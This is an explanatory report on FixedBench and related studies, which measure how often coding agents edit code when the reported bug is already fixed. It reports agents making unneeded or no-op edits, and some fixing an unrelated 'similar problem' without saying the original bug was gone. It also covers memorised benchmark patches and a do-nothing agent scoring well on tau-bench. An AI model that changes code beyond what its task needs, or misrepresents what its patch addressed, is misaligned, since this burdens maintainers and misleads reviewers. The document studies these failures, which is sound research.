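# Whether coding agents wrongly change code when no change is needed

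## How coding agents handle bug reports, and when the right patch is empty

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code in a software repository (the store of a program's source code and its history) to carry out a task. One common task is resolving bug reports. A user describes a fault, and the agent investigates and submits a patch, which is a set of proposed line changes. A developer often reviews the patch before it is added to the code, but some teams have automated the whole process, so the code changes without anyone reviewing it.

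Another developer may fix a bug before a coding agent opens the report. The right patch is then empty, meaning that it changes no executable code. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested five models from early 2026 on such reports, using a benchmark called FixedBench. The agents still changed working code in 35 to 65% of cases. The researchers suspect that the cause is training, which consists mostly of tasks that require a change.

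### From report to patch

*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, divides the handling of a bug report into five stages. The agent first interprets the report, which may be vague or come with logs and screenshots. It gathers context from the code, documentation and change history. It identifies the files and functions that probably need to change, then edits them. Finally, it validates the patch, for instance by running the project's tests, and revises or discards it if it fails.

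The model in a coding agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes the model's commands to a shell, a search tool or a test runner, returns the output, and ends the session when a stopping rule applies. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. Some systems set the order of the stages in advance. Others let the model choose each step, including whether to run any code before the first edit.

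None of the five stages checks whether the bug still exists. Chen and colleagues define the task as producing a patch, which assumes that one is needed. Their last stage does include running the code to see whether the reported bug occurs, which developers call reproduction, but its purpose there is to filter out bad patches.

It matters whether an agent checks for the bug before it edits the code. ETH SRI, the laboratory at ETH Zurich behind FixedBench, published records of individual agent runs on code whose bug the developers had already fixed. One report concerned dbshell, a command in the web framework Django that opens a database's own command-line client. GPT-5.4 mini edited the client code for PostgreSQL databases, ran the relevant test only afterwards, and submitted the unneeded change. On a report from a smaller project, opshin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked through the recent history,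 found that the latest commit (a saved change to the repository) had already solved the problem, and left the code alone. These runs involved different models and different reports, so they only illustrate the point.

*IssueLighter* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to judge bug reports rather than fix them. The agent first tries to reproduce the bug in the version the reporter was using and, if it succeeds, tries the latest version. If the bug appears only in the reporter's version, it has since gone away. If it appears in neither, it may never have existed, or the agent may have failed to trigger it. Testing only the latest version would not distinguish these cases.

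### How researchers build the tasks, and how models learn from them

Most measurements of coding agents rest on tasks with a known answer, and the best-known source of them is SWE-bench, which draws on real projects hosted on GitHub. Its raw material is the pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers either merge into the code or turn down. Gloaguen and colleagues describe how SWE-bench Verified, the version that human engineers checked, came about:

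1. The builders collected pull requests from open-source Python projects.
2. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed at least one test file.
3. They ran the tests on the code before and after each change, and kept a pull request only if at least one test failed before it and passed after it. Anything that broke during installation or at run time dropped out.
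4. Software engineers read the remainder and removed tasks with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests.

Each pull request supplies the text of the issue, the repository $R$ as it stood before the fix, the developers' own fix $X^*$ (the golden patch) and the reference tests $T^*$. By construction, $T^*$ fails on $R$ and passes on $R \circ X^*$, the repository after the golden patch. The agent receives the issue and $R$, and returns its own patch $\hat{X}$. The issue counts as resolved if $T^*$ passes on $R \circ \hat{X}$, and the resolution rate is the share of issues resolved.

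Building tasks from merged pull requests is a sensible way to get thousands of realistic problems that can be marked automatically, but it excludes every bug report that maintainers closed without changing the code.

Developers also use tasks of this form to train models. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, comes reinforcement-learning post-training. The model attempts a task many times without needing to see an example solution, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. For coding tasks, the score can be one point if the tests pass and zero if they fail. This method also strengthens habits that accompany success without contributing to it. If every task requires a change, an attempt that ends without an edit never earns a point, which is the reason for suspecting that training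 teaches agents to change code even when no change is needed.

### Three starting states and two errors

An agent can receive the same issue with the code in different states. Gloaguen and colleagues distinguish three, and write $X^P$ for an earlier patch that failed to resolve the issue.

| State of the code | Reference tests at the start | Correct response | Error in deciding whether to act |
|---|---|---|---|
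| Bug present, $R$ | Fail | Fix the bug | Wrongful abstention |
| Bug partly or wrongly fixed, $R \circ X^P$ | Fail | Complete or replace the earlier fix | Wrongful abstention |
| Bug already fixed, $R \circ X^*$ | Pass | Say that the bug is gone and leave the code alone | Unneeded edit |

Here, an agent abstains if its patch changes nothing except comments, documentation or tests. An agent that finds the bug gone can therefore add a regression test, which many maintainers would welcome, and still be counted as correct.

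An unneeded edit is a change to executable code that the task did not require. It may do no visible harm, but someone has to read and maintain the extra code, and each edit could break something that worked. The usual grading method, running reference tests, does not catch these edits. If the bug is already fixed, the tests pass before the agent starts and still pass after any edit that preserves the tested behaviour. An agent could make a pointless change to every already-fixed repository and still have a perfect resolution rate, so researchers have to examine the patch itself.

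Wrongful abstention is the opposite mistake, when the agent leaves the code alone although the bug is still there. This is more likely when the code is partly fixed, because the history may include a recent commit that mentions the issue even though the fix is incomplete. An agent that takes the commit message as proof will stop too early.

Human developers also dismiss reports of real bugs. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) describes how Facebook's engineers dismissed a report of a security hole because it lacked technical detail. The hole was real, and it let anyone post on other users' walls. In the bug trackers studied, about 3% of the reports that developers had closed as not reproducible were later marked as fixed, and roughly two thirds of those fixes involved a code change. Developers are therefore known to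 have wrongly left the code alone in about 2% of such closures. The true figure is probably higher, since a bug that nobody reported again would not be counted.

Neither error rate is very informative without the other, because a program that never edits anything would score perfectly on stale reports and be useless otherwise.

Agents often fix a real bug but also add unnecessary defensive checks, irrelevant edits or features that nobody requested. ETH SRI treat that verbosity as a known fault and isolate a separate problem, the case in which the best patch is empty. This case is easier to measure because the correct number of changed lines of executable code is zero. When a bug is real, competent programmers may fix it in five lines or in fifteen, and deciding which lines are surplus takes judgment. Either problem can also occur without the other. For example, an agent that writes bloated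 fixes could still recognise that a reported bug is already gone.

### How common stale reports are

Gloaguen and colleagues motivate their work by stating that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports. The number comes from a study of nine software projects, whose results Cavalcanti (2009) reports by project in *A Bug Report Analysis and Search Tool*. The 49% is the figure for the e-mail program Thunderbird. The web server Tomcat had 8%, and the average over the nine projects was 28%. The data end in 2008.

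More importantly, a duplicate report need not be stale. Cavalcanti counts a report as a duplicate if an earlier one describes the same problem. If two users report the same crash before anyone fixes it, the second report is a duplicate, but an agent that opened it would still be right to fix the bug. So the 49% figure is a maximum from one project, for a category that only partly overlaps with stale reports.

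Reports of bugs that another change has already fixed are hard to count directly, partly because bug trackers have no label for them. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Zhang et al., 2022) lists the usual labels for closed reports, including fixed, invalid, wontfix, duplicate and worksforme. Such a report could plausibly be closed under any of several of these. In *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021), developers said they might close a duplicate as worksforme if the bug no longer occurs in the latest release. The same label is used for bugs that nobody could trigger in the first place.

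Reports closed as non-reproducible are therefore a good place to look for bugs that had already been fixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues examined 188,319 reports from six bug trackers, excluding those marked duplicate or invalid, and found that developers had closed 17% as non-reproducible at some point. They then read 1,643 of these reports and found that in 45% of them, other changes had already fixed the bug, sometimes without anyone knowing which change it was. Multiplying the two shares suggests that roughly 8% of all the reports described bugs that had already been fixed. This estimate is crude because the sample did not weight the projects by size, and the share of non-reproducible reports ranged from 4% in a commercial company's tracker to 28% in Firefox's.

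Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on 576 non-reproducible reports from Firefox and Eclipse and found that a lower share, about 29%, were duplicates of bugs that developers may have fixed earlier.

The most recent figures are lower still. Ran and colleagues examined 520 closed reports from three Python projects (pandas, scikit-learn and mypy), filed after early August 2025 and closed by early March 2026. Only 13 of them, or 2.5%, described a bug that a later version had already fixed. The researchers could not reproduce another 26. They had excluded 68 duplicates beforehand, but even if all of those had also described already-fixed bugs, the share would be only about 14%.

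The short window probably lowers the number. No report in that sample was more than seven months old when it was closed, whereas the non-reproducible reports in the 2014 study had stayed active for 396 days on average. The longer a report stays open, the more likely it is that another change will fix the bug. An agent clearing a backlog of several years should therefore meet many more stale reports than one that answers each report within minutes of its arrival. The evidence seems to suggest that a few per cent of fresh reports and perhaps 10% of old ones describe bugs that have already been fixed, with large differences between projects.

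Stale reports are also a small share of the cases in which the code should stay as it is. Ran and colleagues judged 257 of their 520 reports (49%) invalid, meaning that maintainers did not accept the central claim. The largest group, 97 reports, came from users who had misunderstood how the software was supposed to behave, so there had never been a bug to fix. An older study cited in *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) likewise classed 45% of invalid defects as software working as designed.

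*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 agent pull requests that maintainers had not merged, and in 142 of them the same work already existed in another pull request. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes 110 of 353 rejections to process reasons, which include duplicates and superseded changes but also inactivity. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's pull request that became obsolete when a newer contribution covered the same work. Agents evidently often do redundant work, but these counts do not give the rate of stale bug reports. If the competing pull request was still waiting for review, the agent's copy of the code still contained the bug, so the agent would have had to check the open pull requests, rather than test the code, to discover that its work was redundant.

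## How FixedBench measures unneeded edits, and what it found

FixedBench takes an ordinary coding benchmark and changes the state of the code that the agent receives. Gloaguen and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They drew 200 tasks at random from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.
2. For each task they applied the developers' golden patch and committed it, so that the fix became the latest change in the project's history.
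3. They gave the agent the original bug report and let it work until it submitted a patch.
4. They removed comments, documentation and tests from that patch and checked whether anything was left.

In the main experiment, the agent received a plain-issue prompt containing only the text of the bug report, with no instruction to edit and no hint that the bug might already be fixed. The agent also had the full Git history, which records each commit, and an environment in which the project's tests would run, so it could have found the fix by checking the latest commit. The researchers call this the best case. For their worst case, they deleted the history and left the agent to install the necessary packages itself.

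### The abstention score

In the paper, a repository $R$ is a set of files, and a patch $X$ is a set of pairs $(f, c)$, where $f$ is a file and $c$ is a line that the patch inserts, changes or removes. The size $|X|$ is the number of such lines. The result of running a test $s$ on $R$ is $\mathrm{exec}(s, R) \in \{P, F\}$, where $P$ is a pass and $F$ is a fail or an error.

A filter goes through the agent's patch $\hat{X}$ line by line. It drops a line if the file has no code suffix such as `.py` or `.c`, if the file's path contains a test marker such as `test_`, if the line starts with a comment marker, or if it lies inside a docstring (the block of text that documents a Python function). Write $\hat{X}'_i$ for what remains of the patch on task $i$. The correct abstention rate over $n$ tasks is

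$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i, \qquad A_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat{X}'_i| = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here is an invented case. A user once reported that a function called `parse_date` crashed on an empty string, and the developers fixed it by adding `if not value: return None`. An agent receives the old report and submits five new lines:

| File | New line | Effect of the filter |
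|---|---|---|
| `docs/changes.rst` | Empty dates no longer crash. | Dropped, no code suffix |
| `tests/test_dates.py` | `def test_empty():` | Dropped, test file |
| `tests/test_dates.py` | `assert parse_date("") is None` | Dropped, test file |
| `dates.py` | `# Guard against missing input` | Dropped, comment |
| `dates.py` | `if value is None: return None` | Kept |

The patch has $|\hat{X}| = 5$ and $|\hat{X}'| = 1$, so $A = 0$ and the agent fails the task. The developers' check already catches a missing value, so the last line has no effect. If the agent had left that line out, the filter would have removed the whole patch and the agent would have passed.

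### Results under the plain-issue prompt

Gloaguen and colleagues ran each of the five models in its vendor's harness: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. They also ran GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar, an open-source harness. Across all these pairings, the rate of unneeded edits ranged from 35 to 65%.

Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 130 of the 200 tasks (65.0%) and GPT-5.4 mini on 121 (60.5%). GPT-5.3 Codex was also in the leading group in its vendor's harness, where no model abstained more than 67% of the time. In Sorcar, it abstained 57.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B did worse.

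With 200 tasks, chance alone can move these figures by several points. The usual 95% interval for a proportion of 0.65 is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx \pm 0.066,$$

or 6.6 percentage points, which puts Sonnet 4.6 between about 58 and 72%. The interval for GPT-5.4 mini is slightly wider, at 6.8 points. The gap of 4.5 points between the two models is therefore too small to rank them. Halving the intervals would take about 800 tasks, more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

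The paper reports two scores for GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning effort set to extra high, 60.5% in the main results and 65.8% in a separate experiment on reasoning effort. It doesn't explain the difference, which is small enough that it could be due to random variation between runs.

The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for changes in the agent's surroundings, which mattered about as much. In the worst case, with no history and no working environment, Sonnet 4.6 abstained in 50.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 52.5%.

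Even in the best case, FixedBench by default leaves out the developers' new tests, which an agent would normally have. SWE-bench only uses pull requests that changed a test file, so in the real projects these tests arrived together with the fix. When the researchers restored them, abstention rose to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Both models still edited the code more than a quarter of the time, even though they could run a test written for that bug and see it pass.

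FixedBench also makes the task easier for agents by always making the fix the latest commit. In a busy project, dozens of other changes may have followed the fix before an agent opens the outdated report. The default figures lie between those for the more and less favourable conditions, and are probably a fair guide to what these two models would have done in practice.

### Why the first version found far fewer abstentions

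The ETH Zurich researchers published an earlier version of the study as a blog post in March 2026, and its results looked much worse. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from AGENTbench, their own collection of tasks from newer and less well-known projects. The Claude models and GLM-5 abstained about half the time, while most of the others abstained less than 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini abstained 24% of the time, compared with 60.5% in the paper.

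The difference in tasks can't account for the whole gap. If the 24% covers both collections, it corresponds to about 56 abstentions in 235 tasks. At the paper's rate, GPT-5.4 mini would have abstained on about 60 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks alone, so its overall score would have been about 26% even if it had edited every AGENTbench repository. An agent that abstains on most tasks in one collection is unlikely to abstain on none in the other, particularly as the AGENTbench reports include the commit at which the bug was present.

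A difference in the prompt is a more likely explanation. The post doesn't give its baseline prompt. In the paper, adding an explicit request to edit the codebase cut GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate to 36.5%, which would cover about two thirds of the gap. An instruction to reproduce the bug first raised abstention from 24% to 30% in the post. In the paper, this instruction gave 47.5%, higher than with the request to edit but lower than with the bare report. The post's baseline therefore behaved like a request to edit. The rest of the gap may come from the AGENTbench tasks or from the reasoning effort, which the post doesn't state.

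The post's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Its conclusion gives 70% as the highest rate of unneeded changes, but a model that abstains 24% of the time makes them in 76% of instances.

| Conditions | Sonnet 4.6 abstains | GPT-5.4 mini abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Blog version, 235 tasks | About 50% | 24% |
| Paper, worst case | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Paper, best case | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Paper, best case plus the developers' tests | 72.7% | 70.0% |

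The finding that agents often edit finished code holds across set-ups, though the rate varies widely. A single model's rate of unneeded edits ranged from 30 to 76% depending on the set-up, a wider spread than the paper found between its five models. A rate reported for one model therefore means little without the prompt used to measure it.

*Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026), a response to the blog version, blames the instructions rather than the agents. The comparison between the two versions partly supports this. But the plain-issue prompt contains no instructions beyond the report, and the best models still edited working code in at least a third of cases. A competent developer given an old ticket would know, without being told, that they could close it without changing the code.

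### Whether the edits were really unneeded

FixedBench assumes that no further change is needed once the golden patch, the developers' fix, has been applied. The paper describes its tasks as human-verified, but the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified checked for unclear reports and unfair tests, and did not assess whether the fix could be better.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches without telling them who had written each one. These included 47 golden patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would have merged only about 68% of the golden patches. If maintainers would request changes to roughly a third of golden patches, some of the edits that FixedBench counts as failures might be changes that a maintainer wants.

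This objection is probably weak. METR treat the 68% mainly as a measure of noise in reviewers' judgments, since the same maintainers put the average golden patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable. The maintainers also reviewed old code without the usual automated checks, and standards may have changed since it was written. The objection would excuse an agent's edit only if the agent had found the same shortcoming that a maintainer would complain about. Gloaguen and colleagues report evidence against this. An automated judge classed nearly half of Sonnet 4.6's failing runs as containing an edit with no effect on behaviour, though human annotators used that label less often. The paper's list of limitations doesn't mention incomplete golden patches. A blind review of the agents' edits by maintainers, modelled on METR's, would show how many were worth having.

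SWE-bench Verified has other known faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently. The audit found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a specific implementation detail, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned.

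Faults of that kind make a resolution rate unreliable but barely affect FixedBench, because its abstention score doesn't depend on running the tests. A misleading report is more of a problem, since an agent might reasonably conclude that the developers' fix did not address the reported problem. Suppose, as a worst case, that all the faulty tasks have misleading reports. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks among the 500, so a random sample of 200 would include about 33. Even if Sonnet 4.6 had edited the code in all 33, and been right to do so, it would still have made unneeded edits in 37 of the other 167 tasks, or 22%.

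OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could recall some of the benchmark's golden patches or task descriptions, evidently from training. Gloaguen and colleagues reply that their design avoids this problem, because a memorised patch doesn't help when the right response is to change nothing. This is only partly convincing, because a model that remembers the fix might recognise it in the file and conclude that the work is done. The benchmark would then make agents look better than they are. The lower scores in the blog version, where more than half of the tasks came from obscure projects, are compatible with this possibility.

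### What the pass mark hides

FixedBench scores each task as pass or fail. An agent that adds one redundant line fails, as does one that rewrites three files, so the 35 to 65% figure doesn't measure how much code the agents added.

The filter can also wrongly fail or pass an agent. Suppose an agent writes a script called `repro.py` to check for the bug, finds the bug gone and forgets to delete the script. The file has a code suffix and no test marker, so the agent fails under the paper's rules, although all it did was leave a stray file behind. METR removed such leftovers by hand before showing patches to maintainers. A change to a configuration file without a code suffix would pass, even if it altered how the program runs. The paper doesn't count how often either error occurs.

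An agent can score well on some benchmarks by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Gloaguen and colleagues guard against this by running the same prompts on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the bug is present and a do-nothing agent would score zero. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.0% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 60.8%. The researchers also test the agents on partly fixed code.

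Those resolution rates come from the ordinary runs, in which the bug was still there, although the paper prints them beside the abstention rates for already-fixed code. Sonnet 4.6, for example, is listed with 65.0% abstention and 72.0% resolution, which doesn't mean that it left 28% of the already-fixed repositories broken. The paper doesn't report whether the reference tests still passed after the agents edited working code, so it offers no evidence that the unneeded edits broke anything.

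The check would take little effort, since the patches and the tests already exist. It would miss some errors, because agents could pass the tests with an incorrect patch on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to an earlier analysis cited by Zhu and colleagues. For now, the only harm that FixedBench demonstrates is the extra code itself. Gloaguen and colleagues base their case on the accumulating burden of such code, known as technical debt, and that case is reasonable even if the extra code breaks nothing.

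The tasks are also all in Python and mostly from popular projects, as the researchers acknowledge. Rates might differ in other languages, but there is no strong reason to expect compilers, which check and translate code in languages such as Java or Rust, to prevent unneeded edits. A compiler rejects invalid code, but a redundant check is valid.

### A second experiment, and newer models

A smaller experiment with the same design reached a similar conclusion. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, committed the golden patch for ten SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick five times on each task using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source harness. The models submitted changes in 60 to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs.

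These rates look worse than FixedBench's, but Mehta counts any non-empty patch as a failure, even one that only adds a test. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 added a test in about 69% of the runs in which it correctly abstained. If those tests stayed in its patches, its score would fall from 65% to about 20% under Mehta's rule. FixedBench's rule, which allows added tests, is better because such tests are useful.

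Mehta's sample is also very small. If the fifty runs per model were independent, the margin of error on GPT-5's 40% would be about 14 points either way. But the five attempts at each task tend to end alike, and if they always did, the margin would be about 30 points. The experiment is useful mainly because someone else, using a different harness and mostly different models, also found that agents edited finished code more often than not.

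Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model in Mehta's experiment newer than its counterpart in FixedBench, and it too edited the code in at least 60% of runs. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published FixedBench scores for later models. LogicStar, which sells automated software maintenance and employs two of the paper's five authors, described the benchmark in *We Study Where Agents Fail. Then We Design Around It* (2026) but gave no new results.

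The published rates may well be out of date, because coding ability has risen quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models went from solving 23.3% to 80.3% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, within eight months. Abstention may not have improved along with coding ability. In the blog version, the models that abstained most were those most inclined to push back on nonsensical requests, not those with the best coding scores.

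## What agents check before they edit

To handle a stale bug report correctly, an agent has to gather evidence about the current code, recognise that the bug is gone, and refrain from editing. A failure at any of these steps leads to an unneeded edit, so the patch alone doesn't show which step failed. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore analysed Sonnet 4.6's traces, which record the commands the agent ran and their output. In about three quarters of the runs that ended in an unneeded edit, the agent gave no sign of recognising that the bug was gone. In the rest, it recognised this but edited the code anyway.

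### How the researchers classified the traces

The researchers read 50 traces by hand and drew up ten categories of behaviour. A run can fall into several categories. The paper doesn't assign the categories to steps, but most fit one step fairly clearly.

| Step | Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Check Git history | Looks through past commits for an existing fix |
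| Gather evidence | Reproduced in historic codebase | Runs an earlier version of the code to confirm that the bug once existed |
| Gather evidence | Reproduced before edit | Tries to trigger the bug before changing the main code |
| Gather evidence | Reproduced after edit | Tries to trigger the bug only after changing the main code |
| Recognise | Realizes bug already fixed | States explicitly that the reported bug is completely fixed |
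| Edit or refrain | Add defense in depth | Adds a fallback to catch the reported problem |
| Edit or refrain | Add test | Adds a test for the reported problem |
| Edit or refrain | Unrelated fix | Fixes a similar problem instead of the reported one |
| Edit or refrain | No-op edit | Makes a change that leaves the program's behaviour as it was |
| Edit or refrain | Backtracks on fix | Cancels its own changes |

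GPT-5.4 then labelled the traces. This judge was given the agent's commands and their output, but not the agent's written reasoning, which had misled the judge when the researchers tried including it. The researchers compared the judge's labels with human labels on 50 traces. Across all categories combined, the humans agreed with 80.5% of the labels the judge applied (its precision), and the judge found 75.0% of the labels the humans applied (its recall). It did worst on no-op edits, which are hard to spot without knowing the codebase. The 50 traces came from runs in which the prompt asked for an edit, so the judge's accuracy on the plain-issue runs may have been somewhat different.

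### What distinguished the runs that abstained

Under the plain-issue prompt, with the full history and a working environment, Sonnet 4.6 abstained in 130 runs and edited the code in 70. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's percentages and the sizes of these two groups.

| Behaviour | Share of abstaining runs | Share of editing runs | Abstention rate when the agent did this | Abstention rate when it didn't |
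|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the Git history | 63.8% | 31.4% | 79% | 49% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% | 75% | 57% |
| Recognised that the bug was fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% | 87% | 19% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% | 76% | 49% |

Checking the commit history was more strongly associated with abstaining than reproducing the bug was. The benchmark may partly explain this, because the fix is always the latest commit and a glance at the log is enough to find it. For Sonnet 4.6, it seems too strong to call patching without first reproducing the bug the deciding factor, as ETH SRI did in its blog post. About half of the runs that correctly abstained had not tried to reproduce the bug, and 21 of the 70 runs that edited had tried to reproduce it first.

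These are also only correlations. Some reports come with a short script that triggers the bug, which makes the bug easy to reproduce and probably makes it easy to see that it is gone. An agent may also look at the history because it has already read the code and suspects that someone has fixed the problem, so the check only confirms what it suspected.

Every bug in this experiment had already been fixed, so an agent that trusted every commit message would have done as well as one that tested the fix. The traces show whether Sonnet 4.6 reached the right conclusion, but little about how good its reasons were.

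### Failing to notice and failing to hold back

The paper doesn't work out how many unneeded edits came from each kind of failure, but its figures are enough for a rough split. Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 35% of runs, and had recognised the fix in 25.7% of those:

$$0.35 \times 0.257 \approx 0.09, \qquad 0.35 \times 0.743 \approx 0.26.$$

Under the plain-issue prompt, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code for about 26 of every 100 stale reports without recognising that the bug was already fixed, and for about 9 despite recognising it. Most of its failures therefore came from not verifying that a change was needed.

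The judge's mistakes could shift this split, but probably not reverse it. If the judge missed a quarter of the recognitions and reported no false ones, the 9 becomes 12. If it missed none but a fifth of those it reported were false, the 9 becomes 7. The two failures would be equally common only if the judge had missed about half of the recognitions in the editing runs, twice its overall miss rate. The 26 is still more likely to be too high than too low, because an agent might have noted the fix in its hidden reasoning and never mentioned it again.

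It is harder to tell how many of the failures to verify came from not looking and how many from misreading the evidence. Of the 70 runs in which Sonnet 4.6 edited the code, it checked the history in 22 and tried to reproduce the bug first in 21. It therefore skipped both of these checks, the two most obvious ones, in at least 27 runs (39%), and in as many as 48 if the two groups overlap completely.

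More checking would not necessarily reduce unneeded edits by a corresponding amount. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs, up from 68.0%, but it abstained from editing about as often as before. The instruction also included making a fix, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of checking. But it suggests that some agents that now miss the existing fix would still edit the code if they noticed it.

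### What the agents changed instead

If the reported bug is gone, an agent that edits the code must change something else. In 87.1% of the 70 editing runs, the judge found that Sonnet 4.6 had fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one. In 47.1%, it had made an edit with no effect. By the judge's labels, at least 24 runs contained both.

In at least 43 of the 61 runs where the agent fixed a similar problem, it never said that the reported bug was gone. One plausible explanation is that the agent assumed the bug existed, couldn't find it in the place described, and fixed the nearest thing that looked wrong. The label doesn't show whether the similar problem was real, and some of these fixes may have been improvements. Even so, an agent that fixes something else without saying so has not answered the report, and a maintainer reading the patch might well believe that the original bug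 had been there until then.

Agents that abstained were more likely to add a test. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that these agents channelled their tendency to act into verification. A simpler possibility is that some of them found out the bug was gone by writing a test and seeing it pass. The percentages can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether the test came before or after the decision to abstain.

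The runs that ETH SRI published include a success and both kinds of failure. In one, a user had reported on Django's bug tracker that the dbshell command ignored the settings for PostgreSQL client certificates, and had predicted that the fix would be trivial. GPT-5.4 mini ran a test after its edit, but the developers' fix was already in place, so the test could not show whether the edit had done anything.

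The opshin report named the commit at which the bug had occurred, which made it easier for Sonnet 4.6 to succeed. An agent only had to look at what had changed since then, but models other than GLM-5 and the Claude models rarely did.

The last example comes from openai-agents-python, a library for building agents. GLM-5 correctly found that an earlier commit had fixed the reported problem. It then changed an unrelated part of the code to fix a bug that did not exist, and committed the change without checking whether it had any effect. Better verification of the original report would not have helped, because GLM-5 had already reached the right conclusion about it.

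### Checks that come too late

Coding agents run many of their checks after the edit. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label each turn of an agent's work on SWE-bench Verified as locating the problem, reproducing it, fixing it or verifying the fix. When the agents had a planning tool, which keeps a written task list in view, the median run fell from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral Medium 3.5. Most of the reduction came from less verification after the edit, and the share of tasks solved fell by only 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively.

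Those were ordinary tasks with real bugs, where checks after the edit at least test the patch. On a stale report, the same checks are misleading. The agent edits the code, runs the reproduction script, sees no error, and concludes that its edit fixed the bug. The script would also have run without error before the edit, which would have given the agent a reason to stop. Moving one check to the start of the run should therefore add very little work.

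Agents that investigate before editing also seem to fix more real bugs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that devoted more of their first ten steps to patching solved fewer (−0.78). Much of this may reflect model quality. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, edited immediately and solved 15% of tasks, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 waited about nine steps and solved nearly 80%. One exception was an agent built on ByteDance's Doubao, which solved 78% of tasks with almost no testing.

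The same study found that each agent kept to its own routine regardless of patch size. If that also holds for stale reports, an agent that usually edits early will change the code before it can learn that no change was needed. But the study included no stale reports, and Sonnet 4.6 was less rigid in FixedBench, where it tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs.

Some harnesses include a step for reproducing the error but no instructions for acting on the result. The prompt for SWE-agent, one of the harnesses Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, lists the steps as exploring the code, reproducing the error, editing the source, rerunning the script and considering edge cases. It doesn't cover what to do if the error does not appear.

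### When evidence is easier or harder to find

Changing the evidence available to the agent is a better test of cause and effect than comparing runs. When Gloaguen and colleagues restored the developers' tests, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini each made between a fifth and a quarter fewer unneeded edits. When they took away the Git history and the prepared environment, abstention fell by 15 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 8 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

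If the runs under each condition are independent, the margin of error on these differences is about 9 or 10 points, so only Sonnet 4.6's 15-point fall is clearly larger than chance. But all four changes go in the expected direction, so the effect of evidence is probably real. The researchers removed the history and the environment together, so the experiment can't show which loss did more damage.

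The traces suggest that agents in the unprepared environment often could have checked but didn't. Under the plain-issue prompt, even abstaining runs included far fewer attempts to reproduce the bug there than in the prepared environment. Under the abstain-or-fix prompt, 82.8% of abstaining runs in the unprepared environment included such an attempt, almost the same as the 81.4% in the prepared one. Sonnet 4.6 could evidently install the packages and run the code when its instructions gave it a reason to.

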